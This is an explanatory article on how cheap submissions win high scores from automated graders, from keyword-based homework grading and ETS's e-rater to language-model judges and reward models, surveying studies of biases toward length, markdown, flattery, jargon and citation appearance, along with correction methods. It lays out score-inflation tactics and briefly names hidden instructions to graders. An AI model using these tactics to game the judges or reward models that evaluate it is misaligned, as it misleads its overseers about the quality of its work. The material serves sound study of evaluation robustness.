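# How low-effort submissions win high scores from automated graders, and what has been done about it

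## How automated graders score a text and what counts as gaming them

An automated grader is software that gives a text a quality score, or accepts or rejects it, without a person reading it. Exam boards use these graders to mark essays, some platforms to decide which contributions to pay for, and AI developers to compare models. The score doesn't always reflect the work behind the text. In 2020 Lazare Simmons, a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, Dana Simmons, realised that an algorithm was doing the grading. She experimented and found that an answer earned marks if it had two full sentences followed by a list of keywords with any plausible link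 to the question. Her son began to score 100% on every assignment, and she wrote in a post quoted by The Independent that he had gone "from an F to an A+ without learning a thing".

One question asked how Constantinople's location had helped the Byzantine Empire. The words he threw in included "caravan", "ship" and "India", according to Slashdot, which quoted the original report in The Verge. The trick worked because of a scoring rule that Edgenuity described on its website. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* noted that on some questions, an answer with no listed keyword earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. On others, the percentage depended on the number of keywords.

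Large testing programmes use more elaborate software than this, and they use it extensively. A New Jersey official told Government Technology that software alone scored about 90% of the essays on the state's tests in one recent year. Texas put 9,690,388 answers from its reading and language arts tests through an automated engine in spring 2024, and 72.2% never went to a human scorer, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

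### Four kinds of grader

The oldest design scores an essay by adding up measurements of it. Researchers have built essay graders this way since the 1960s, and the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, has run one called e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that such systems do not read and understand an essay as a person does. The software computes measures that tend to correlate with qualities a human reader judges directly, such as fluency and diction.

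A text goes in, and the program turns it into a short list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature (in e-rater these cover such things as error rates, organization and vocabulary). It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The grader then converts the total to a single score on the exam's scale. The weights usually come from a statistical procedure, which picks those whose totals come closest to the scores people have already given a few hundred essays. In the second version of e-rater, experts can also set the weights by judgment. Either way, the same weights apply to every essay. If vocabulary level has a weight of 0.3, one extra unit adds 0.3 points whether the essay is brilliant or incoherent. Edgenuity's keyword rule was about the simplest possible grader of this kind, with one feature and almost no arithmetic.

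A model trained on human scores relies more on data. Texas, for example, has published the procedure for its engine, which Cambium Assessment built. People first score a sample of answers. Cambium uses 70% of the sample to train the models, 15% to combine their outputs and 15% to test the result. The inputs are measures of writing quality and features tied to meaning. For each part of the essay rubric (the written scoring criteria), one model predicts the first human rater's score and another predicts the second's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine calculates the most likely sum of the two scores.

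Texas raters give 0, 1 or 2 for spelling and grammar. Suppose one model gives those scores probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The two scores can add up to 2 in three ways (0 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 0), so the probability of that sum is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.39. No other sum is more likely, so the essay gets a 2. The models are trained to predict the score a human rater would give, so they can pick up any pattern in the training essays that helps predict it, whether or not a rater would defend that pattern as a reason for the score.

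A language-model judge is a general large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that works from written instructions and needs no training on the exam. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text, C is the surrounding prompt with its criteria, ⊕ means joining the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. When the judge scores one text, the prompt typically holds the task, the criteria and a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and the model writes a number. When it compares two texts, both go into the same prompt, and the model names the better one or, in some cases, calls a tie. Developers then count wins over many comparisons to get a ranking. Gu and colleagues report that language models agree with people more closely on comparisons than on scores, and that small changes to the prompt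 can shift the result.

But comparison needs a second text, and an exam or a payment decision often involves only one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of building a judge for that situation, using five models and four sets of expert-graded answers. Giving the model a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and outperformed more complicated pipelines.

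The last kind is a judge with a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer. The prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the submission and an instruction to decide whether the two answers match. The judge usually outputs yes or no. If the reference answer is "56" and the submission ends "so the product is fifty-six", a program that compares characters would reject it, but a language model can accept it. The reference makes the job much narrower because the judge no longer has to know the subject, but the decision still comes from a language model reading text that the contributor wrote.

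Real systems mix these designs. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a grader for a test of personal and professional skills. A language model checks an answer for particular behaviours, and a regression trained on human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

### What counts as gaming

A test's construct is the quality it is meant to measure. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), a paper from the exam company Pearson, defines gaming as answering with "construct-irrelevant response strategies" that give a false or unclear picture of what the person can do. It places these behaviours on a spectrum, based on how far they stray from the construct, how badly they misrepresent the person, and how much the person intends it.

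Exams are meant to measure ability because they certify people. A platform that buys product reviews, or a benchmark that ranks AI models' answers, is meant to assess the text itself. In both cases, gaming can be defined as raising a score without improving the quality it should measure. That quality differs from test to test. It includes spelling in a writing exam, but not in Walsh and Ivan's skills test, so they designed their grader to ignore spelling. When they added random typing errors to the answers, scores hardly changed until about a third of the characters were wrong.

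Their study also found that attempts to game a grader can fail. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average only slightly, to 3.28.

Gaming is harder to distinguish from honest improvement. Pupils who learn that a grader rewards examples may add more of them, and their essays may be better for it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a change gaming if it raises the predicted quality without changing the true quality, and improvement if it raises both. They imagine a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get past the screen really do improve. But good engineers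 may just happen to contribute more, in which case the extra contributions raise only the score. Inspecting the screening software is not enough to tell which is true. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure.

Their model also accounts for the effort each change takes. A person chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where x is the starting point, f is the score and c is the effort of making the change. This explains low-effort submissions, because if padding takes a minute, research takes a week and both raise the score equally, people will pad. But a grader that measures only a symptom of quality can still encourage quality if faking the symptom takes more effort than producing it honestly. For example, a grader that counts pages will lead a pupil to learn some Byzantine history if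 that is the easiest way to fill four pages.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal analysis of whether institutions should disclose how their algorithms decide, notes that people sometimes correct an algorithm's mistake by adapting to it. For example, a pupil with a sound answer might reword it so that a keyword grader recognises it. It would be odd to call this gaming, because the substance of the answer is the same and the score is now closer to what it deserves.

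If an AI system writes a good text and careful readers would give it the same mark as the grader, the grader has made no error, even if the contributor broke exam rules. On a platform that only wants good text, there may be nothing wrong with submitting it. The grader makes an error when its mark is higher than the readers', and the error is only the difference between the two marks. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, describes a comparison of AI-generated and human essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in which e-rater gave the AI essays higher scores than trained human raters did.

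Contributors can also hide instructions to the grader inside a text. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) raises this as a risk for future exams. Hidden instructions attack the software's security rather than imitate quality.

### Measuring agreement, and measuring failure

Developers mostly judge a grader by its agreement with human scores. Exact agreement is the percentage of texts on which grader and human give the same score. Mean absolute error is the average distance between their scores. Correlation shows whether they put the texts in a similar order, but a consistently harsh grader can still correlate well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that twelve language-model essay graders had similar correlations, though their severities were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

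The usual headline figure in educational testing is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) ÷ (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences between scores, missing by three points counts nine times as much as missing by one. In Texas, Cambium flags a question as performing poorly if the engine's kappa is more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters, or if its exact agreement is more than 5.25 percentage points below theirs.

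Three other measures help assess gaming. Score inflation is the score a submission receives minus the score that careful expert readers would give it, so a text that receives a 5 but would get a 2 from experts has an inflation of 3 points. Attack success rate is the share of gamed texts that reach a chosen goal, such as a pass or a gain of at least two points. It means little unless the goal is reported with it. False positive rate is the share of bad submissions that a grader accepts as good, so a grader that accepts 10 of 200 bad answers has a rate of 5%. (In writing about cheating detectors, a false positive usually means honest work that the detector flags.) A grader can have a low false positive rate and still have a high attack success rate, because the bad answers in most test sets come from people who were trying to answer the question.

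### Why good agreement does not prove resistance to gaming

Before deploying a grader, developers compare its scores with human scores on a validation set, which consists of texts they held back from training. If 5 of the 1,000 texts in a validation set are gamed, and the grader overscores each by 3 points on a 6-point scale, they raise the mean error by 0.015 points.

Nobody would notice the gaming from the agreement statistics, even though each of the five contributors has turned, say, a 2 into a 5. If the grader also misses by one point on 300 of the honest texts, which would be unremarkable, the mean absolute error is 0.300 without the gamed texts' errors and 0.315 with them. Exact agreement drops by at most half a percentage point. Kappa is more sensitive because it squares the errors, but it falls by only about 0.02 if both sets of scores have a standard deviation of one point. All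 of these results would be within the Texas tolerances.

The validation set may also leave out the texts most relevant to gaming. Texas computes its agreement figures after removing answers that the engine or the human raters had marked with special codes, for instance because they mostly repeat themselves or stray off topic. This is reasonable for measuring how well the engine applies the rubric to ordinary answers, but the resulting figures don't show how well it handles unusual ones.

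Attali and Burstein point out that a grader based only on essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as human raters agree with each other. Such a grader would not be valid, and anyone who knew the rule could raise their score by typing more. They also record an old objection that essay graders work only as long as writers act in good faith, and at the time they could find only one published study that had tested it directly. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, observe that people who build language-model judges also typically check validity by correlation with some reference measure, which covers only one aspect of validity.

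The share of gamed texts can also rise above five in a thousand. Developers often collect validation texts before anyone has a reason to study the grader. Once money or a university place depends on the score, contributors have that reason, and a trick that works can spread. If a fifth of them used the trick in the example, the mean error from gaming would rise from 0.015 points to 0.6, even with no change to the grader.

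## Why surface features raise scores

Surface features raise scores because good texts usually have them. People who write strong essays also tend to write longer ones, with a wider vocabulary and fewer mistakes, so a grader trained on human marks will use all three to predict the score. This makes its predictions more accurate for essays written in good faith, but weak essays with these features also get credit for quality they lack.

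Suppose a grader can see only how polished a text is. Measure polish and quality in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below their averages, and suppose the two correlate at 0.6 in the texts the grader learned from. The line that best predicts quality then has a slope equal to the correlation:

predicted quality = 0.6 × polish

A contributor who adds 2 standard deviations of polish without changing the ideas raises the predicted quality by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, an average text polished this much gets the score of a text better than 88% of the others.

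If everybody added the same amount of polish, the texts would rank the same and only fixed pass marks would become too easy. More likely, some people add a lot and others add none. Suppose this new variation is unrelated to quality and as large as the original variation. The variance of polish then doubles while its covariance with quality stays the same, so the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42. Polish now accounts for 18% of the variance in quality, down from 36%.

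A grader that keeps its old formula does worse than you would expect from the new correlation. Its mean squared error rises from 0.64 to 1.00, the same error it would make by giving every text the average mark. Retraining on the new texts would cut the slope to 0.3 and the error to 0.82, but 2 units of polish would still add 0.6 to the score.

Real graders use more than polish. Suppose the grader also has a measure of substance that correlates with quality at 0.8, and that substance and polish are correlated only because each is correlated with quality. The best formula now gives polish a weight of about 0.28, so the same 2 units add about 0.56. The weight would be zero only if the measure of substance were perfect. We should therefore expect graders to give polish the most weight where substance is hardest to check.

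*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a case of a cue failing in this way. The judges compared answers to questions about images and favoured the more informative one. In the original benchmark, that preference pointed to the wrong answer in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. The researchers then removed pairs until the preference pointed to the wrong answer in half of those left, which made it useless as a cue, and the same judges did only slightly better than guessing.

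### Where language-model judges get their preferences

A language-model judge can grade without being trained on exam marks, so its preferences must come from elsewhere. One likely source is chatbot training, in which developers show people pairs of answers, record which they choose, and train a program called a reward model to predict those choices. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

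*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

They then tested what models had learned from patterns like these. Another model rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly preferred answers with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice), while reward models tended to choose answers with more of it (+0.36). Over all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

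This evidence traces the overvaluing of surface features to training data only for reward models. Commercial chatbots used as judges in the same study also overvalued several of the features, but their makers don't publish the training data, so the explanation remains a plausible guess for them.

### How much each feature counts

A grader can have good reason to prefer some surface features, since headings can make a text easier to read and a longer answer may cover more of the question. The cleanest test for bias changes only the feature and checks whether the grader rewards the change more than careful readers do. Few studies do both, so the evidence below varies in strength.

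In the broadest comparison, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language-model judges chose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and separately compared them on 87 attributes such as clarity, verbosity and correctness. For each judge, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The size of an attribute's weight shows how much that attribute counts in the judge's choices.

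| Attribute | Weight in the judges' own verdicts | Match with reference labels | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 78.8% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 73.7% | 64.2% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 58.7% | 92.5% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| Evidence use | 0.54 | 65.1% | 93.0% |
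| Linguistic complexity | 0.46 | 63.1% | 91.3% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 61.2% | 84.5% |
| Depth | 0.27 | 64.7% | 89.6% |

In the first column, the average attribute has a weight of 1. The weights ignore the direction of the preference, so the 0.80 for verbosity includes judges that dislike long answers. The second column gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer with more of the attribute was also labelled as better in the dataset, where 50% would be chance. Those labels came from people, AI systems or a benchmark's own criteria, not from the judges' verdicts. The third column gives the percentage of the time that two judges that disagree about the winner still agree on which answer has more of the attribute.

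Correctness counts about five times as much as verbosity, but this comparison may understate the influence of length. The regression divides credit among overlapping attributes, so some of that influence may be counted under elaboration, detail and breadth. The low weight for depth probably has the same cause. A judge's opinion of which answer is correct may also depend partly on which one looks better.

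The third column shows that judges that disagree about the winner almost always agree on which answer is wordier, but agree only about two times in three on which has the correct final answer. This resembles the grader in the worked example, which measures surface features more precisely than substance.

The judges also differ a good deal. Cao and colleagues used the same attribute comparisons in every judge's regression. Formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, but no surface feature ranked first for any other judge. The largest positive weight was on calibration (how well an answer's confidence fits the evidence) for six of the others, on meeting the question's constraints for four, and on correctness, strategy or following instructions for the rest.

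In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked automated judges to score chatbots overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999, correctness at 0.881 and conciseness at 0.114. The researchers then altered the top chatbot's answers. Adding one important error to each answer lowered the chatbot's score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

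The near-perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The same judge produced both scores, so a good impression could lift both, and chatbots that write well often know more too. The alterations are stronger evidence, since it is hard to see why a reader who wanted information would mind sarcasm so much more than a major error. The two studies used different judges and methods, so the higher weight on correctness in 2026 doesn't prove that judges have improved.

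### Length, vocabulary and effort

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge would have called a tie. The net preference for the longer answer (the share of verdicts for it minus the share for the shorter one) was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. So padding would help a contributor with some of these judges and slightly hurt with another.

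In a second test, Soumik paired complete answers with truncated versions. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Even the judges that most favor padding therefore also reward completeness, so a preference for length is partly worth keeping.

Whether a longer text is better depends on the material. In Nectar, one of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used, the AI-supplied labels favoured the longer answer 79% of the time. In another, where a benchmark determined the right choice, the longer answer was right only 27% of the time. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found almost no link between length and the judge's score on its chemistry questions, with correlations of 0.15 or less. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specialised models, but the extra length didn't raise their scores.

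People rarely add one surface feature at a time. They ask a chatbot for a good text and get several features at once. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested the effect of urging models to do well. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, half of them with the added urging. Three judge models that couldn't see the instructions compared the results. Excluding ties, the texts written with the added urging won 76.8% of the time overall and 84.0% of the time for essays. Translations gained least, at 61.8%, perhaps because a translator can't add much to the original.

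The essays written with the exhortation were 17 words longer on average and had about 10 more rare words per thousand. Another language model, which also had not seen the instructions, rated their arguments as deeper. The panel's choices had an association of 0.20 with length, 0.12 with depth of argument and 0.10 with rare words. In a second set of essays, written without the exhortation, the association was stronger with depth (0.24) than with length (0.18). The depth ratings cover at most 120 pairs of essays in each set, so these differences may be due to chance.

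The chatbot did the extra work, and the person asking for the essay only had to write a sentence or two. Part of the gain may be real improvement. No humans graded the texts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 84% a careful human reader would have agreed with.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence that judges overvalue difficult vocabulary, because people voted on the same pairs. When the rewritten version added jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

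### Formatting and tone

Soumik also compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, with net preferences from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was closer to neutral at +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

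Thirty pairs and two people are a small sample, and other readers may like formatting more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. Those readers were judging answers to short, everyday questions, where they may want a list, but an essay examiner might not. An automated judge that is nearly right about formatting for such questions could therefore be badly wrong about it for essays.

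Graders have less reason to reward tone. The commercial judges chose an answer that flattered the questioner about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Vagueness also helped when Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that made many broad claims with answers that made a few specific ones, mostly on questions about language research. The reward models again disagreed with the human majority in more than half the cases. Broad claims touch on more of a subject, which can be mistaken for depth, and they are harder to prove wrong.

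The evidence on assertiveness is weaker. Cao and colleagues compared existing answers and didn't rewrite any to sound more certain. The more assertive answer was the labelled winner 64.9% of the time, so some of its appeal may be deserved. People and models often sound surer when they know the answer. A better test would change only the tone of a wrong answer.

### Citations

A citation helps a reader because it leads to a source that supports the claim. A judge that can't open the source has only a name, a year and perhaps a link. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and four language-model judges treat citations in answers to scientific questions. Only the people could consult the sources.

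Hou and colleagues fitted a regression to their larger dataset of 12,249 pairs of answers, controlling for length, content and the number, diversity and age of citations. When an answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the automated judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to. People were 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer with more citations in total. Two of the judges showed no clear effect of total citations, and one, a reward model called Skywork, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with more of them.

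The second dataset has only 169 pairs, but some of its answers are obviously faulty because their in-text citations don't match the reference list. People penalized an answer 10.1 points for each additional standard deviation of these mismatches. The automated judges applied no comparable penalty.

When Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in the references' titles or replaced the publication years, all four judges became less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Random wrong years from the past had a larger effect than years in the future, even though future years are impossible. Swapping the links so that they led to the wrong papers made a difference of only 2 to 4 points. The judges reacted to how the references looked, and hardly at all to wrong links, which would stop a reader from finding the source.

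### Prose like the judge's own

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This would matter for low-effort submissions, since a contributor might draft with the same model that does the grading. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had three models judge answers from a group of chatbots that included themselves. Mistral Large beat a fixed opponent 32.7% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge.

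But most of that jump came from general leniency, as Mistral also raised GPT-3.5's win rate, from 19.3% to 28.9%. That leaves about 3 points that might be favouritism. All three judges put the five chatbots in the same order. When choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers, Soumik's newer judges didn't consistently favour their own family's. Favouritism seems real in some judges but smaller than the preference for formatting.

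A model's preference for its own answers is also hard to measure, because a strong model's answer may in fact be the better one. Only an independent expert reading can determine whether it is.

### When polish becomes cheap

Human readers have relied on surface features too. A well-written paper or a carefully tailored job application took time and skill, so readers could infer something about its author. Chatbots have made both easy to produce, and there is now evidence of how this affects what readers can infer.

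*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., Science, 2025) analysed preprints from three large repositories. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in manuscripts with no sign of AI assistance, but with a worse chance in those that a detector classed as AI-assisted.

Polish that is unrelated to quality, as in the worked example, can only pull a correlation towards zero. The correlation can turn negative only if weaker work gains more polish than stronger work. With the numbers used earlier, it would turn negative if a one-unit drop in quality came with more than 0.6 units of extra polish. That could happen if people with weaker papers use chatbots more, although the study can't establish the cause and detectors misclassify some texts.

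The harm to honest contributors is clearer in hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before chatbots spread, employers would pay noticeably more for a worker whose application was closely tailored to the job, but afterwards they would not. The researchers then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, a good letter no longer helped strong applicants stand out, and employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

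### Correcting for length and style

If length sways a judge by a predictable amount, it should be possible to subtract it. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which chatbots answer 805 questions and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. A chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Their regression predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

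log-odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the general difference in strength between the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the second, ΔL is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length is associated with winning. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The third term allows for γₓ, the difficulty of question x, which may affect the two models differently.

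After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The new rate estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If the length term is 0.6 and the other terms add up to zero, the original win rate is about 65% and the corrected one is 50%.

Scores on the original benchmark depended heavily on answer length. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so by definition it scored 50% against itself. Asking it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. After the correction for length, the same instructions produced scores of 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell 8 places.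 The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Style can also sway human voters, and *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes how Chatbot Arena corrects for it. The site ranks chatbots using a regression in which the log-odds of chatbot A beating chatbot B equal the difference between their strengths. Style control adds four differences between the answers to the regression: their length, and their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. It then ranks the chatbots by the strengths estimated with these differences included. The coefficient for length was about 0.25, while none of the formatting features exceeded about 0.03. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

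Both corrections attribute to length the effects of anything correlated with it. Suppose one unit of extra length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning by itself, one unit of useful content adds 0.5, and answers one unit longer contain 0.6 units more useful content on average. A regression that includes length but not content will estimate the effect of length at roughly 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Setting that term to zero removes the 0.2 of bias, but also the 0.3 that came from more useful content.

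Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes we want to compare answers as if they had the same length. Doing so would be a mistake in Hou and colleagues' smaller dataset, where an answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win with people but at most 11.2 points more likely to win with any of the automated judges. Removing the judges' preference for length there would make their choices differ more from people's.

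Unfair deductions for length would be a bigger problem in an exam or a payment decision than in a benchmark. A benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, so a few unfair deductions may not change a chatbot's rank. A contributor who submits a single report, and makes it long because the subject requires it, would receive the full deduction.

Corrections can also create new ways to game the score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a chatbot's answers down to a few characters, leaving only its best ones intact. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and compensated for them, raising the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate. A fixed answer that ignored the question later topped the corrected ranking.

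Other remedies try to change the judge. The simplest is to tell it to disregard length, but when Hou and colleagues added this instruction, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which a good plain answer beat a worse one with an exaggerated feature. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by about 4 points each for lists and flattery because the retraining had overcorrected.

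Without changing the judges, Cao and colleagues used the labels in each dataset to learn new weights for the judges' attribute comparisons. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and agreement rose for all 21 judges. Unlike a fixed deduction for length, this method can reward long answers where readers value them and penalise them elsewhere. It needs trustworthy labels for the kind of text being graded, which must come either from texts written before contributors start to game the new weights or from readers who aren't misled by polish.

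## Padding, nonsense and memorised templates in exam scoring

Researchers have been trying to fool e-rater since at least 2001. Its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), has published how the software works, so the reason an attempt succeeded is usually clear.

### How e-rater arrives at a score

The second version of e-rater, as Attali and Burstein describe it, measures ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two concern structure. Organization is how closely the essay follows a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, and development is the average length of those parts. Two more measure how rare the words are and how many letters they average. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of human-scored essays on the same question. One records which of the six score levels the essay most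 resembles, and the other how closely it resembles the best essays.

Only the last two depend on the subject of the question, and they ignore word order, so shuffling all the words in an essay would change neither. On average they carry 15% of the weight, while organization and development generally carry the most.

To combine the features, e-rater first expresses each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then takes a weighted average of these numbers, A, and stretches the result to match the marks that people give:

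S = m + s × (A ÷ d)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a human rater's scores, and d is the standard deviation of A. In Attali and Burstein's data, m was 3.67 and s was 1.31 on a scale of 1 to 6. Suppose development has a weight of 0.2 and d is 0.5. If a writer pads an average essay until its parts are 2 standard deviations longer than usual, and nothing else changes, A rises from 0 to 0.4. The score then rises from 3.67 to 4.72 (3.67 + 1.31 × 0.4 / 0.5), which rounds to 5 instead of 4.

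Length can also help indirectly. For statistical reasons, e-rater adds one to the number of errors before calculating the error rate. A flawless 250-word essay therefore has a rate of 1 in 250 and a flawless 1,000-word essay a rate of 1 in 1,000, so the longer essay gets more credit for accuracy.

### ETS tests its own software

Attali and Burstein could find only one published test of essays written in bad faith, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). It used the first version of e-rater, which had more than 60 features. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) include the researchers' summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote 63 essays meant to score either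 higher or lower than they deserved.

Inflating a score was easier than lowering one. The writers expected e-rater to overscore 30 essays, and it scored 26 of them above the average of two trained readers. They expected it to underscore 24 essays, but it did so for only 10. Eight of the 30 (27%) gained at least two points on the six-point scale.

The largest gains came from repeating the same paragraphs several times, with or without small changes in wording. Rambling essays and essays with faulty logic also scored too high if they had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Some of the smaller gains might have occurred without any trick. In another ETS study from the same period, e-rater gave fewer very high and very low marks than people did, so a very poor essay would tend to score too high anyway.

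That other study used ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, and e-rater came within one point of the human raters on 93% of them. It did so on only 65% of the bad-faith essays, although the two human readers still came within a point of each other on 92% of those. E-rater's high agreement with human raters on ordinary essays therefore did not predict how well it would score bad-faith ones.

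ETS added filters for off-topic or repetitive essays. In a 2014 summary, Powers, Burstein and colleagues note that newer versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated text and send them straight to human raters.

A candidate might try to raise their score by memorising a list of impressive synonyms. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this on GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. Their program replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score, according to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*.

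This favours e-rater, but the swaps changed few words in each essay. Perelman (2020) points out in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that 5% of a 200-word essay is 10 words. If each new word is four letters longer than the old one, the average word length rises by 0.2 letters. Rounding may also have hidden some gains. If the swaps raised every essay's unrounded score by 0.15, and those scores were spread evenly between whole marks, 15% of the essays would gain a mark and the other 85% would show no change.

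### A general test of susceptibility

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, turned such experiments into a method that works for any grader. A patent from ETS by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, lays out the steps. Take a set of real answers and let the engine score them. Make the same kind of change to every answer, such as adding 15 words from the question, and let the engine score them again. The average difference is the score lift:

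lift = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [score(changed answer i) − score(original answer i)]

N is the number of answers. The tester then repeats the process with other changes, in different amounts and combinations.

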